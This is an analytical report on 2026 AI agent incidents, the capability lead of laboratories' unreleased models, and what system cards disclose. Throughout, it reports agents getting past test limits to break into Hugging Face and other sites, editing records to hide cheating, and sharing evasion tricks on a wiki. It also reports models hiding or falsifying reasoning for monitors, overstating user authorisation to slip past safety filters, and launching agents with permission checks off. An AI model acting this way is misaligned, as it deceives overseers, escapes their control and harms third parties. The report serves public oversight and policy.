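Anthropic went public six days after finding its first three cases, but months had already passed because nobody had read the transcripts with this question in mind. A duty to check the transcripts after each test could have sped up disclosure by months, whereas a reporting deadline that starts when the company finds out would have sped it up by less than a week.

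The wiki case is different because, according to Reuters, OpenAI's officials knew and kept quiet. The Hugging Face case falls somewhere in between. The public learned that OpenAI's agents were getting past their limits about eight weeks after the first warning in late May, but for most of that time the people who decided what to announce didn't know either.

### Tens of thousands of incidents

Axios reported on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents (Mills, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, 2026). Some of the incidents involved government sites, according to Common Dreams (*AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents*, 2026).

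The number is alarming, but how often agents misbehave also depends on the number of runs in which an incident could have happened, where a run is one agent's attempt at one task. Ten thousand incidents in a hundred thousand runs would average one incident for every ten runs, which would make misbehavior common. In a billion runs, the same number of incidents would be very rare, though each would still be just as unwelcome to the site's owner.

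Anthropic's July review is useful because it gives both the number of runs involved in incidents and the total number of runs. The first three cases involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That rate is a minimum because the review missed at least one case. The review also covers only hacking tests in which Claude might have reached the internet.

Developers also run tests meant to provoke bad behaviour, and these give much higher rates. If a model tried to escape in 1.5% of runs of such a test, one would expect about 4,500 attempts in 300,000 runs. At the rate that Anthropic found, the same number of runs would contain about 13 break-ins. The first estimate is about 350 times the second, partly because not every attempt succeeds and partly because the first test was designed to tempt the model.

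Applying the 1.5% to several hundred thousand runs of all kinds would therefore be a mistake. Most runs ask a model to do something possible, such as fix a bug or fill in a spreadsheet, and trouble seems to occur mostly when the task is impossible. At the time of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed. OpenAI also found that running a model with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce its tendency to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. A hundredfold drop would reduce 4,500 attempts to 45.

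A low rate is also not very reassuring, because multiplying it by the number of runs gives a fair picture only if the runs don't affect one another. At Hugging Face, one agent's discovery spread to hundreds of others within hours.

None of these estimates reaches tens of thousands. The investigators may have been looking at many millions of runs, or they may have been counting small events. The German wiki counts as one incident, or as 15,000 if each edit is counted separately. Researchers at the AI Security Institute stressed that their 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours. The count also depends on how thoroughly people search. CTech carried a Reuters report that OpenAI and outside experts were reviewing logs from earlier in the year. Such a search can raise the total even if no agent has done anything new.

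Congress took up the subject on 30 September, four days after Mills's report. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, described a subcommittee hearing at which senators discussed whether developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. The chairman, Josh Hawley, said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. METR's president told the senators that policymakers need "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). A count of incidents does not meet that need unless it comes with a denominator.

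### Could outsiders have found out?

In *Who checks what AI can do?*, an August 2026 editorial in *Science*, the security researcher Thorsten Holz gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta credit for reporting the incidents. But he argues that nobody outside the laboratories could have discovered, reproduced or verified them. The most important findings about frontier AI are also the hardest to check, because the evidence from tests of unreleased models stays inside the companies.

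He is right about Anthropic's first cases, since the victims Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. He is also right about reproducing the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the research model that led the attack, a sensible precaution that also prevents outsiders from repeating the test.

Outsiders can discover an incident when it leaves traces on somebody else's computers, so he goes too far on discovery. Hugging Face, an outsider, caught the intruders before OpenAI did, and a few weeks after the editorial, volunteers found the wiki using only public pages and server logs. But outsiders can't easily discover the experiment behind an incident. Hugging Face knew that an AI had attacked it but not whose AI it was, and the researchers studying the wiki had to infer OpenAI's part from account names and visits to the site.

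The laboratories' defenders can point out that the companies reported most of these cases, and quickly once they understood them. Anthropic could have stayed silent, since the victims in its cases suspected nothing. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, accept that the companies deserve credit but find the arrangement fragile, because the public knows "only because the companies involved chose to tell us". That describes Anthropic better than OpenAI, which had less choice because Hugging Face had already gone public, informed law enforcement, and held a clue that pointed to OpenAI. OpenAI apparently did have a choice about whether to disclose the wiki case, and it stayed silent.

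Most of the known incidents caused no known harm. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models it offers to the public, the extra websites received something like spam, and OpenAI told ITPro that it had found nothing else as serious as the July break-in. The exceptions include the worst of Anthropic's cases, in which Claude got into a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. Other harm may have gone undetected, because the victims of a break-in don't always know that it happened.

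Some critics object to calling the agents "rogue". In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach insists on separating what the models did from what the system around them permitted. Experts quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) blamed preventable weaknesses in test environments that people had built, and the article noted that the models were trying to complete their assigned tests. Anthropic considers its first three cases closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values.

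The objection is fair for those three cases, because a model told it is in a simulation has some reason to treat what it finds as simulated. The objection is weaker for the agents that altered records of their own actions to hide their cheating. If the critics are right that human carelessness was the main problem, the case for scrutiny is stronger, since an outsider can check a network connection more easily than a model's motives.

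### What earlier scrutiny could have changed

OpenAI had two weeks between the alarm of 27 June and the break-in. If it had been required to send an outside body a short report on each alarm, somebody would have had to write down that agents were messaging each other and getting past their limits, and explain why the test was still running. The reader of that report might have agreed with the staff on call. But a second group of people would have had the information, and a large part of the problem was that it didn't spread inside OpenAI. Taylor, who helped to set up the US government's AI safety work, compares present practice with a chip factory that tests only finished wafers. Measuring at every step shows which step went wrong while the factory can still do something about it.

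A warning might also have helped Hugging Face. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated experiment used leaked Hugging Face credentials to create pages on its site. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July attack. But if Hugging Face had been told in May that AI agents were trying its users' leaked credentials, it might well have searched for more of them. The agents in the July attack started with 14 leaked credentials that they had found in a public dataset.

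In Anthropic's cases, an outsider who asked in February for proof that the test machines were offline could have exposed the January break-in and prevented those that began in April. Irregular might then have checked its tests of OpenAI's models as well. The outsider would have needed the right to ask and to get an answer, but no secret information about Claude.

The AI Security Institute provides outside scrutiny of AI, yet its own researchers let models reach real people without adequate controls. They did not know about other testers' accidents. At the start of July, Anthropic had not yet found its own cases, and OpenAI had not told the public what its staff had seen in May. The institute has since started building controls on when agents can reach the internet, and monitoring that should block harmful actions as they happen. It might have done so before its tests if it had known about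 the other accidents.

Too little is public about Meta's case to say what would have helped.

The wiki edits began in May and went on for roughly two months, so an announcement in August would have come too late to stop them. It would still have changed how people read the reports of 26 August, in which OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack the product of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Readers would have known that OpenAI's agents had also gathered on a public website to share ways of cheating and hiding. The wiki's moderator, who spent part of June deleting the agents' pages while they made new ones, could have used the information soonest.

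## How far ahead of public models are the ones laboratories keep to themselves?

The public first heard of OpenAI's unreleased research model because of its part in the attack on Hugging Face. Laboratories also withhold other models, some for a few weeks and some permanently. The best figures on their lead come from Anthropic, and suggest that between late February and late September 2026, its staff had access to models that were on average about two months ahead of anything the public could use.

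### How many tests become one number

A single test measures such a lead poorly, because one model may be better than another at mathematics but worse at coding. Tests also go out of date, so an old model and a new one may never have been given the same test. A capability index deals with both problems by placing every model and every test on one scale. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research organisation Epoch AI.

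The method resembles the way exam boards compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has an ability, A. Each test has a difficulty, D, and a steepness, s, which measures how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. The index assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D)))

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should therefore score 50%. On a hypothetical test with a steepness of 0.1, a model with 5 more points of ability should score about 62%. On a saturated test, the two models would get nearly the same score.

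A computer estimates the models' abilities and the tests' difficulties together, since neither is known beforehand. It starts from a table of real scores, with many blanks, and searches for the values that come closest to reproducing all the scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if each shares some tests with a third. Only differences between ability values are meaningful, because the zero point is arbitrary, so a model at 160 is not twice as able as one at 80.

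The result depends on which tests the index includes. Anthropic calculates its own version, called AECI, partly from tests it keeps private. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview's scores, warns that Anthropic's figures are therefore not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

### An average lead of five points

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) included a chart of AECI scores for Anthropic's public models and several internal ones. Brinton used the chart in *If it's not safe for the public*, a post of 24 November on the forum LessWrong, to calculate the gap between internal and public models on each day from late February to late September. The gap averaged about 5 points, or 5.4 after accounting for a period when Anthropic had rolled back Claude Fable. A different assumption lowers the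 average to 4.5.

METR's chart dates each internal model from the day when most Anthropic employees could use it. A smaller team closer to the research may have had it for weeks by then, which would make that team's lead longer than the estimate implies. The estimate also depends on the period counted. Brinton's count starts with the arrival of an early version of Mythos Preview, an unusually strong model, which raises the average. It ends when another internal model, Model 4, arrives, so it leaves out Model 4's lead.

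An average also hides how much the gap changes over time. Suppose Heron, the imaginary model, scores 8 points higher than the best model its laboratory sells. The gap is 8 points from 16 March, when the staff get Heron, until its general release on 15 June, and then zero until the next internal model arrives. If that takes another thirteen weeks, the average for the half-year is 4 points, although the gap was never 4 points.

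Anthropic's real gap seems to have moved in much the same way. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 153 and Mythos Preview at about 161, based on scores read off a graph by eye. Later gaps were sometimes far smaller. Another LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), noticed in *dprkay's Shortform* that two internal models on METR's chart had the same dates as public ones and scored only 1.6 or 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress. One of the two was Model 2, presumably the internal model of that name that Anthropic does not plan to release. A model that a laboratory keeps private may therefore not be much better than its products.

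These scores are not very precise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99, with an error range from 151.54 to 158.38. That range is almost 7 points wide, more than the gap Brinton found. It applies to Epoch AI's index, but dprkay describes the error bars on Anthropic's scores as very big too. An average over seven months and several models is more reliable than any one comparison, and errors that affect all of Anthropic's models equally cancel out when one score is subtracted from another. Even so, I would not conclude much from the difference between 4.5 and 5.4.

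### From points to months

How long a 5-point lead lasts depends on how fast scores are rising. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes three of Anthropic's estimates of that rate.

| Pace on Anthropic's index | Time to gain 5 points | Points gained in four months |
|---|---|---|
| 15.5 points a year | 3.9 months | 5.2 |
| 28.8 points a year | 2.1 months | 9.6 |
| 67.4 points a year | 0.9 months | 22.5 |

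The first two rows show the pace before and after Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in late 2025. The third shows the pace if the change came with Opus 4.6 instead. That figure depends almost entirely on the jump to Mythos Preview, which the analysis treats as a likely outlier.

Later evidence favours the middle row. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Multiplying 15.5 points a year by 1.9 gives a little over 29, so Brinton's 5 points are better read as two months of progress than as four.

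All these figures use Anthropic's index, but the pace figures date from April and the gap figure from November, and Anthropic may have changed its mix of tests in between. The close match between 28.8 and 29 suggests that the scale hardly changed. The faster pace also does not seem to come only from Anthropic's choice of tests, since *nostalgebraist's Shortform* reports the same change in Epoch AI's public index.

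The last column of the table matters more for the future. A laboratory that always took four months to release its models would have left the public about 5 points behind at the old pace, but nearly 10 points behind at the new one. It could still truthfully tell a regulator that its release delay had not changed.

The practical effect of a 5-point lead is harder to establish. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* links the index to the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. That length had been doubling about every three months. The index took nearly four months to rise 5 points at the old pace, so a model with that lead should manage tasks almost two and a half times as long.

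Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives a reason to distrust such conversions. The task lengths that index scores predicted models would complete 80% of the time were 33 times those OpenAI observed in its own work, and 41 times Google's. The comparison between two models would still hold if the predictions were too high by the same factor for every model. But Naam also found that the lengths OpenAI observed grew much more slowly from June to October than predicted, so "two and a half times" is probably too high as well.

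### Proofs from models nobody can use

Mathematics offers a different kind of evidence, because a mathematician can check a proof without access to the model that found it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

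In November, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, cites both sets of results as public displays of what unreleased models can do.

The proofs show that these models have remarkable abilities, but not how far ahead of public models they are. To measure that, someone would have to give a public model the same problems, computing power and expert help, and count how many problems it solved. The laboratory's model may also have had the ability before the date of the proof, and laboratories choose which successes to publish. Its lead in hacking or persuading people may be larger than its lead in mathematics, or much smaller.

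### Employees who doubt that their models can be released

Mills's article, which Axios published on 24 November, draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. They also said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests.

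The sources gave two main reasons. Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating. Developers have also relied on a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write misleading reasoning for the monitors. Some employees think researchers can fix these problems. Others want the companies to stop training new models. One option under discussion is to stop releasing frontier models publicly and use them only internally.

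OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins during training and covers its own use of models. Anthropic added that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so had drawbacks, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

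In the replies Axios reports, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic denies that the gap exists. OpenAI's reply covers only releases, and slower releases would widen the gap unless internal use slowed too. Anthropic's reply covers internal use but commits the company to very little.

The sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Two dozen people are also too few to represent companies with thousands of staff. Both accounts may be right, even though "far more powerful" sounds like more than two months of progress. Brinton's count stops in September, two months before the article, and an index that averages many tests can understate a large lead in one field, such as mathematics.

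### What researchers expected

Some researchers expected this months before Mythos Preview existed. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. The interviewers asked whether companies would release models that could substantially speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal and four expected public release. The other six thought it would depend on the company or on government action, or that companies would sell weaker versions and keep the strongest for themselves.

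The paper also gives a higher figure: 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for internal use. Participants generally used "internal" to mean that the public would have no access, though a government agency might. This wording is broader, since a company can reserve more of its models without withholding all of them. The sample is small and not random, and most of the 182 people the team invited declined or did not reply.

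### Reasons to hold a model back

The most common reason interviewees gave for keeping a model private, mentioned by 12 of the 25, was that releasing it would help competitors. Ten mentioned a shortage of computing power, because chips used to serve customers can't run experiments at the same time. One former employee of a frontier laboratory suggested that $100,000 of computing might produce research that would otherwise take $1 million in salaries. If so, serving customers would have to be very profitable to justify diverting computing power from research. Six participants mentioned security, including the risk that outsiders would copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers.

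Releasing a model also takes work that using it internally does not. The podcaster Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, lists safeguards against misuse, user interfaces, arrangements with cloud providers, legal checks and publicity. Customers want a model that can make slides and animated videos, which a laboratory doesn't need for help with AI research. Patel expects the delay before release to grow for these reasons, and each month of delay to be worth more.

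Patel adds that companies may come to fear the public's reaction. If each new model threatened the jobs of another group of office workers, a company could avoid protests and new laws by keeping its best models private. Patel acknowledges that AI has not yet automated such jobs from end to end, so this is a prediction.

Delays meant to protect the public have already widened the gap. *Beware delaying public deployment* gives three examples from 2026: Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos from the public, American export controls that delayed Fable, and the US government's restrictions on GPT-5.6. In each case, laboratory staff could keep using a model that the public could not. Patel and Brinton both want rules to prevent this.

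### Reasons to release it

The need for money is the main pressure on laboratories to release their models, and ten interview participants mentioned it. One of them, a startup founder, thought that people overrate the chance that laboratories will keep models secret, because laboratories need to raise another $20 billion every year and investors want to see revenue grow. OpenAI's handling of Astra fits this view. Business customers were using the model less than four weeks after the company first raised public alarm about its hacking abilities.

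A laboratory that is ahead has reason to hide its best model from competitors, but one whose competitor has just released something better may lose customers unless it responds. Recruitment probably encourages some openness too, since researchers like to work where the impressive results are, and the participants described a culture of boasting about new abilities. But a laboratory can boast by publishing a proof without letting anyone use the model that found it.

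Three participants doubted that laboratories could keep an advantage for long, because employees change jobs, spies steal secrets and other researchers make the same discoveries. Such leaks help competitors catch up and may reveal to the public that a model exists, but they don't let a hospital or a bank use it.

Seven participants expected governments to push for wider access, and one researcher at a frontier laboratory imagined the FBI raiding a company that kept such a model to itself. But the US government's best-known interventions in 2026 delayed releases. Governments may still demand access for their own agencies, which would narrow the gap only for officials.

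The pressure to earn money also has a limit, because a laboratory can satisfy its investors by selling a model that compares well with its competitors' products, even if it keeps a better one to itself. If the leading laboratories all hold back their strongest models, each can keep its customers with a weaker one.

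## What do AI laboratories publish about their models, and what do they leave out?

Laboratories that keep their strongest models private still publish a great deal about the ones they sell. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic published on 1 September 2026, is more than 200 pages long. Some laws now require parts of such documents, but the companies write the documents and decide most of what goes in.

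### Frameworks, cards and risk reports

A company's safety framework sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do about a model that has them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy both use thresholds. A model crosses Anthropic's first threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a known weapon. It crosses the second if it could replace the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 has not reached the second threshold but treats it as past the first, and so blocks dangerous requests and protects the model's parameters from theft. Anthropic also promises in the policy to test its models regularly against such thresholds and publish the findings.

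A company can rewrite its own framework, and Anthropic's reached version 3.0 in February 2026. In 2025, Transformer quoted Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses laboratories' safety work, as calling most frameworks "inadequate, barely better than nothing". Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy expected companies to break their policies, at least in spirit, if AI became very risky within a few years, because she thought they would not have time to prepare the safeguards.

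Anthropic publishes a system card with each model it releases. The card covers the model's abilities, its safeguards, the decision to release it, and how it changes the company's overall view of risk, which is set out in a periodic risk report. The August 2026 report, public in redacted form, describes Anthropic's models and actions as of 15 July. Readers need both documents to follow the argument. In the September card, for example, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (models that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", citing the summer's incidents and referring readers to the risk report for the discussion.

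In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published anything about the model's safety tests. During those weeks, as Transformer pointed out, outsiders did not know whether Google had tested the model for dangerous abilities. Google had promised the Biden White House that it would publish reports on all significant new public models, but some people argued that the promise set no deadline. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the same year without a model card.

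### Two system cards side by side

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out two days after Anthropic's September card. Both companies released successors in November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) picked out what was new and important in that card. The table compares what Anthropic and OpenAI disclose.

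| | Anthropic on Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 | Hard to check from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities | Scores on dozens of tests, with a verdict on each threshold | Critical rating for hacking; GPT-6.2 Astra also rates High for biology and chemistry and for AI self-improvement | Scores of versions that the public cannot use |
| Test conditions | Which version took the tests; most took place in-house | Results with and without adversarial pressure; some outside tests | Whether the model recognised that it was being tested |
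| Failures | Getting round permission checks; reading files outside a sandbox; less honesty under pressure | GPT-6.2 more often leaves known obstacles out of reports on its work | How many failures nobody noticed |
| Internal use | What monitoring caught, as a rate | Less than a page in September, plus a simulation based on internal coding work | How much use, for what, and with how much human steering |

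Both cards are most informative about abilities. Anthropic's card, for instance, gives chemistry experts' ratings of the model's help with weapons scenarios on a scale from 0 to 4. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and a third gave it 0, so readers can see how few people the rating depends on and how much they disagreed.

Anthropic still judges its own results. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range for a higher risk tier in a test of whether an AI could run a campaign to manipulate people. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appears saturated and the people being manipulated were simulated. Those are reasonable objections to the test, although a sceptic would notice that they set aside an unwelcome result. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) went further in criticising the November card, with a heading that accuses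 Anthropic of gaslighting its readers about the risk from automated research. Such criticism would be hard to make if Anthropic had not published its reasoning.

Test conditions are harder to follow. Anthropic tested the final version unless it says otherwise, but the experts who tested the model by asking for help with weapons generally used an earlier version that hadn't been trained to refuse. Anthropic says in one place that Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards than Fable 5.1, and in another that it has none. Presumably the product differs from the tested version, but the reader has to guess. Ordinary customers can't check by repeating the tests, because they can buy only Fable 5.1, which blocks many of the relevant requests.

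Outsiders also cannot check whether a model's training data included the test questions. *Behold Mythos!*, a report on the earlier Fable 5, lists the model's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at the research institute Simula has compared the cards that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish about their models. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* assesses the reporting and does not evaluate the models themselves.

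Anthropic is fairly candid about its models' failures. While monitoring internal use, it found Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, and very occasionally starting other agents with their permission checks turned off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the model's monitored responses. The card's summary does not give the total number of responses, so this could mean fewer than 100 cases in a million responses or nearly 10,000 in a hundred million.

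After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its permitted target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it is being tested, and that in some tests it is better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of tests, sometimes without showing it. A model that recognises a test can pass it without being safe elsewhere, so the score alone doesn't show how the model will behave outside tests.

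Laboratories give the least space to their internal use of models. In the GPT-6 Astra card, the section on internal deployment is on page 7 and takes up less than a page. Elsewhere, OpenAI spends about five pages on forecasting bad behaviour from a simulation of its own staff's coding traffic, and its *Safety overview* mentions stricter isolation and encryption of saved copies of the model. Mowshowitz summarised the GPT-6.2 section on internal use in just two sentences, reporting that OpenAI had been using the models internally with controls similar to those on outside use.

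Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that in pre-release testing the models helped engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, and that they produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A company picks such feats for a launch page because they impress customers, but the feats don't show how much of the company's own research the models were doing.

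### Scoring companies on openness

Researchers at Stanford University and other institutions started the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2023 to compare companies across the industry. They score each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about what it discloses, usually about its flagship model, and give one point for each yes. The questions cover what went into the model (such as data, labour and computing power), the model itself (such as its abilities and risks), and what happens after release (such as who uses it and with what effect).

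*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on how much they disclose about their AI models. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023, when the index covered ten companies, to 58 in May 2024, when it covered fourteen, then fell to 40 in the 2025 edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The large frontier developers scored in the middle. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release.

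The 18-point fall may overstate the decline in openness, because in 2025 the researchers changed some of the questions and added companies, including xAI and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. The index itself also contributed to the rise in 2024, partly because companies disclosed new information in the reports they prepared for it. It is safer to conclude that the gains of 2024 did not lead to lasting openness across the industry.

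The index also measures only disclosure. A company with a dangerous model can earn a point by describing the danger accurately, and every point counts the same, regardless of how much the answer matters to the public. Because the score mostly concerns a flagship product, a laboratory can leave a stronger model unmentioned without losing points.

### What outsiders would want to know about internal use

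Charnock and colleagues set out to fill that gap with a list of 15 items. The list applies to any model that does privileged work inside a laboratory, such as writing training code or testing other models, even if the public can also use it.

Under capabilities, Charnock and colleagues ask what share of a laboratory's computing power for running models internally goes to these privileged models. Models often do better with more computing power for each task, so a large share suggests that they can do more than their training alone would indicate. A rising share would suggest that the laboratory is automating its research faster. The laboratory might object that publishing the figure would reveal its strategy to competitors, who would speed up in response. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing a normalised figure, which would reveal less.

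One item under usage is how long the models typically work without a person steering them, whether for seconds, minutes, hours or days. Outsiders could use this to estimate how far an accident might spread before anyone stepped in. A company whose models work alone for days may expect bad headlines and a call from a regulator if it says so. The paper concedes that summaries can't remove this worry entirely, and argues that companies benefit from finding problems early. The company probably does benefit, but that may not persuade the manager who has to sign the report.

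Outsiders would learn more about a safety mitigation from attempts to defeat it than from a description of it. David Rein, who works at METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. This is why the paper asks about attempts to fool the monitors. Publishing the details could help attackers, and possibly a misaligned model that read them. Charnock and colleagues distinguish descriptions of how a company trains its models to behave, which seldom reveal a weakness, from descriptions of particular safeguards, which may.

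The governance items include roughly how many employees can use the internal models and how senior they are. Broad access increases the risk that an employee will misuse a model, while very narrow access gives a few people control of a powerful system. Companies may consider such details sensitive. The paper also warns that pressure to publish could make a company less willing to examine its own governance, because it might have to report what it found.

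Charnock and colleagues accept that companies may not answer everything at once, so they pick out four items that they think offer large benefits with little burden. For Anthropic, the table covers these four items, marked with an asterisk, and the four described earlier. The paper gives many examples of what companies already publish, and "No example" means that it gives none from Anthropic for that item.

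| Item | Does Anthropic publish it? | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| How internal models' abilities differ from public ones'* | Partly | Anthropic's policy promises that risk reports will cover internal models that may add to the risk; it has disclosed Model 2 |
| Share of internal computing | Related figures only | Growth in its total computing; an average fourfold productivity gain among staff using Mythos Preview |
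| Time without human steering | No example | |
| Share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews* | No example | |
| Safeguards on internal models* | Partly | Some of its monitoring; a promise of central logs that bring concerning behaviour to light |
| Attempts to defeat the safeguards | Partly | Rein's findings; tests of how well the model evades detection |
| Who has access | Indirectly | METR's chart of when most staff could use each internal model |
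| Behaviour it watches for, and planned responses* | Partly | Kinds of misbehaviour that monitoring caught, and how often |

Anthropic is fairly open about what its models can do and how it monitors them. Most of the gaps are about how much it relies on them, although it could give two of the missing answers in a sentence each.

A company could also give false answers. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't easily verify a report without access to the models and the systems around them. They think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because a false statement would leave a written record that regulators could find later. That record deters companies only if someone eventually discovers that the statement was false.

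### Why release is the wrong moment

Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate periodic report to putting all this in the system card, although using the card would spare companies a new document and release is when journalists and customers take notice. A card can describe how internal models helped to build the released model, but it may leave out their other work. If a laboratory let AI agents run experiments for a year and these did not lead to a product, no card would have to mention them.

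Findings can also be out of date by the time a card appears. METR (2026) contributed a summary of its outside tests to the Mythos 5.2 card of 9 November. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR's observations dated from 23 September, 47 days earlier, and concerned a snapshot that METR elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". By the time the public read them, METR had already published a fuller assessment based on much more internal information, and METR told readers to consult that instead.

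Companies sometimes amend their cards after release. Two days after releasing Fable 5 in June, Anthropic corrected several figures labelled with the wrong model's name and revised its description of one set of safeguards. The change log of the GPT-6 Astra card shows that on 22 September OpenAI (2026) added a note about updated alignment tests. A week later it added an appendix about Dots, a new product in which Astra powers always-on agents. The card had not mentioned Dots on release day. These additions were useful, but OpenAI chose when to make them.

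OpenAI's warning about Astra on 7 August showed that a company can warn people about a model before releasing it. But on 1 September OpenAI was still promising to publish more details of its tests in the system card at launch, and the card came out 27 days after the first warning.

Charnock and colleagues propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's internal use changes significantly. Under this rule, the laboratory that built the imaginary Heron would report on 16 March, when its staff start using the model, six weeks before the system card of 27 April. The next report would be due by 14 June, one day before general release, even if nothing had changed. If the laboratory cancelled the release, it would still have to keep reporting, whereas a rule tied to releases would require no further reports.

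It is hard to decide what counts as a significant change. The paper mentions a proposal to require an update whenever something invalidates the company's last published argument that its internal use is safe. A report could then be short if little had changed and detailed after a jump in ability. But the company would be judging its own changes, and frequent triggers might tempt it to rush the reports or file poor ones. A fixed date is easier to enforce, although 90 days is a long time at the recent pace of progress. That pace would add about seven points on Anthropic's capability index over the period.

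### Little research on what happens after release

Companies' published research has a similar gap. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities, dating from January 2020 to March 2025. Of these, 1,178 dealt with safety and reliability. Corporate research increasingly concentrated on the period before deployment, especially on testing models and training them to behave as intended, and paid less attention than before to problems that appear in use, such as bias.

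Only 4% of the corporate papers dealt with high-stakes topics such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, or faults that expose companies to lawsuits. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, since a company that studies the harm its product does may damage its sales or attract regulators. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because in the same study only 6% of the university papers dealt with these topics, and their authors had no such product to protect.

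Access to data probably explains part of the rest. A company can see its users' conversations, its incident reports and its internal measurements, while a university researcher usually has only old or heavily summarised data. Finding out whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice in the tenth week of use than in the first would require records that only the company holds.

The percentages are rough. Strauss and colleagues used an AI model to help sort the papers and searched titles and abstracts for key words, so they will have missed some relevant work. Their data also end before the events of 2026. They note that companies revise their models in response to users' experience. A company that fixed a fault that way without publishing would not appear in the count, and other developers with the same fault would learn nothing from the fix.

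## Can independent evaluators watch on the public's behalf?

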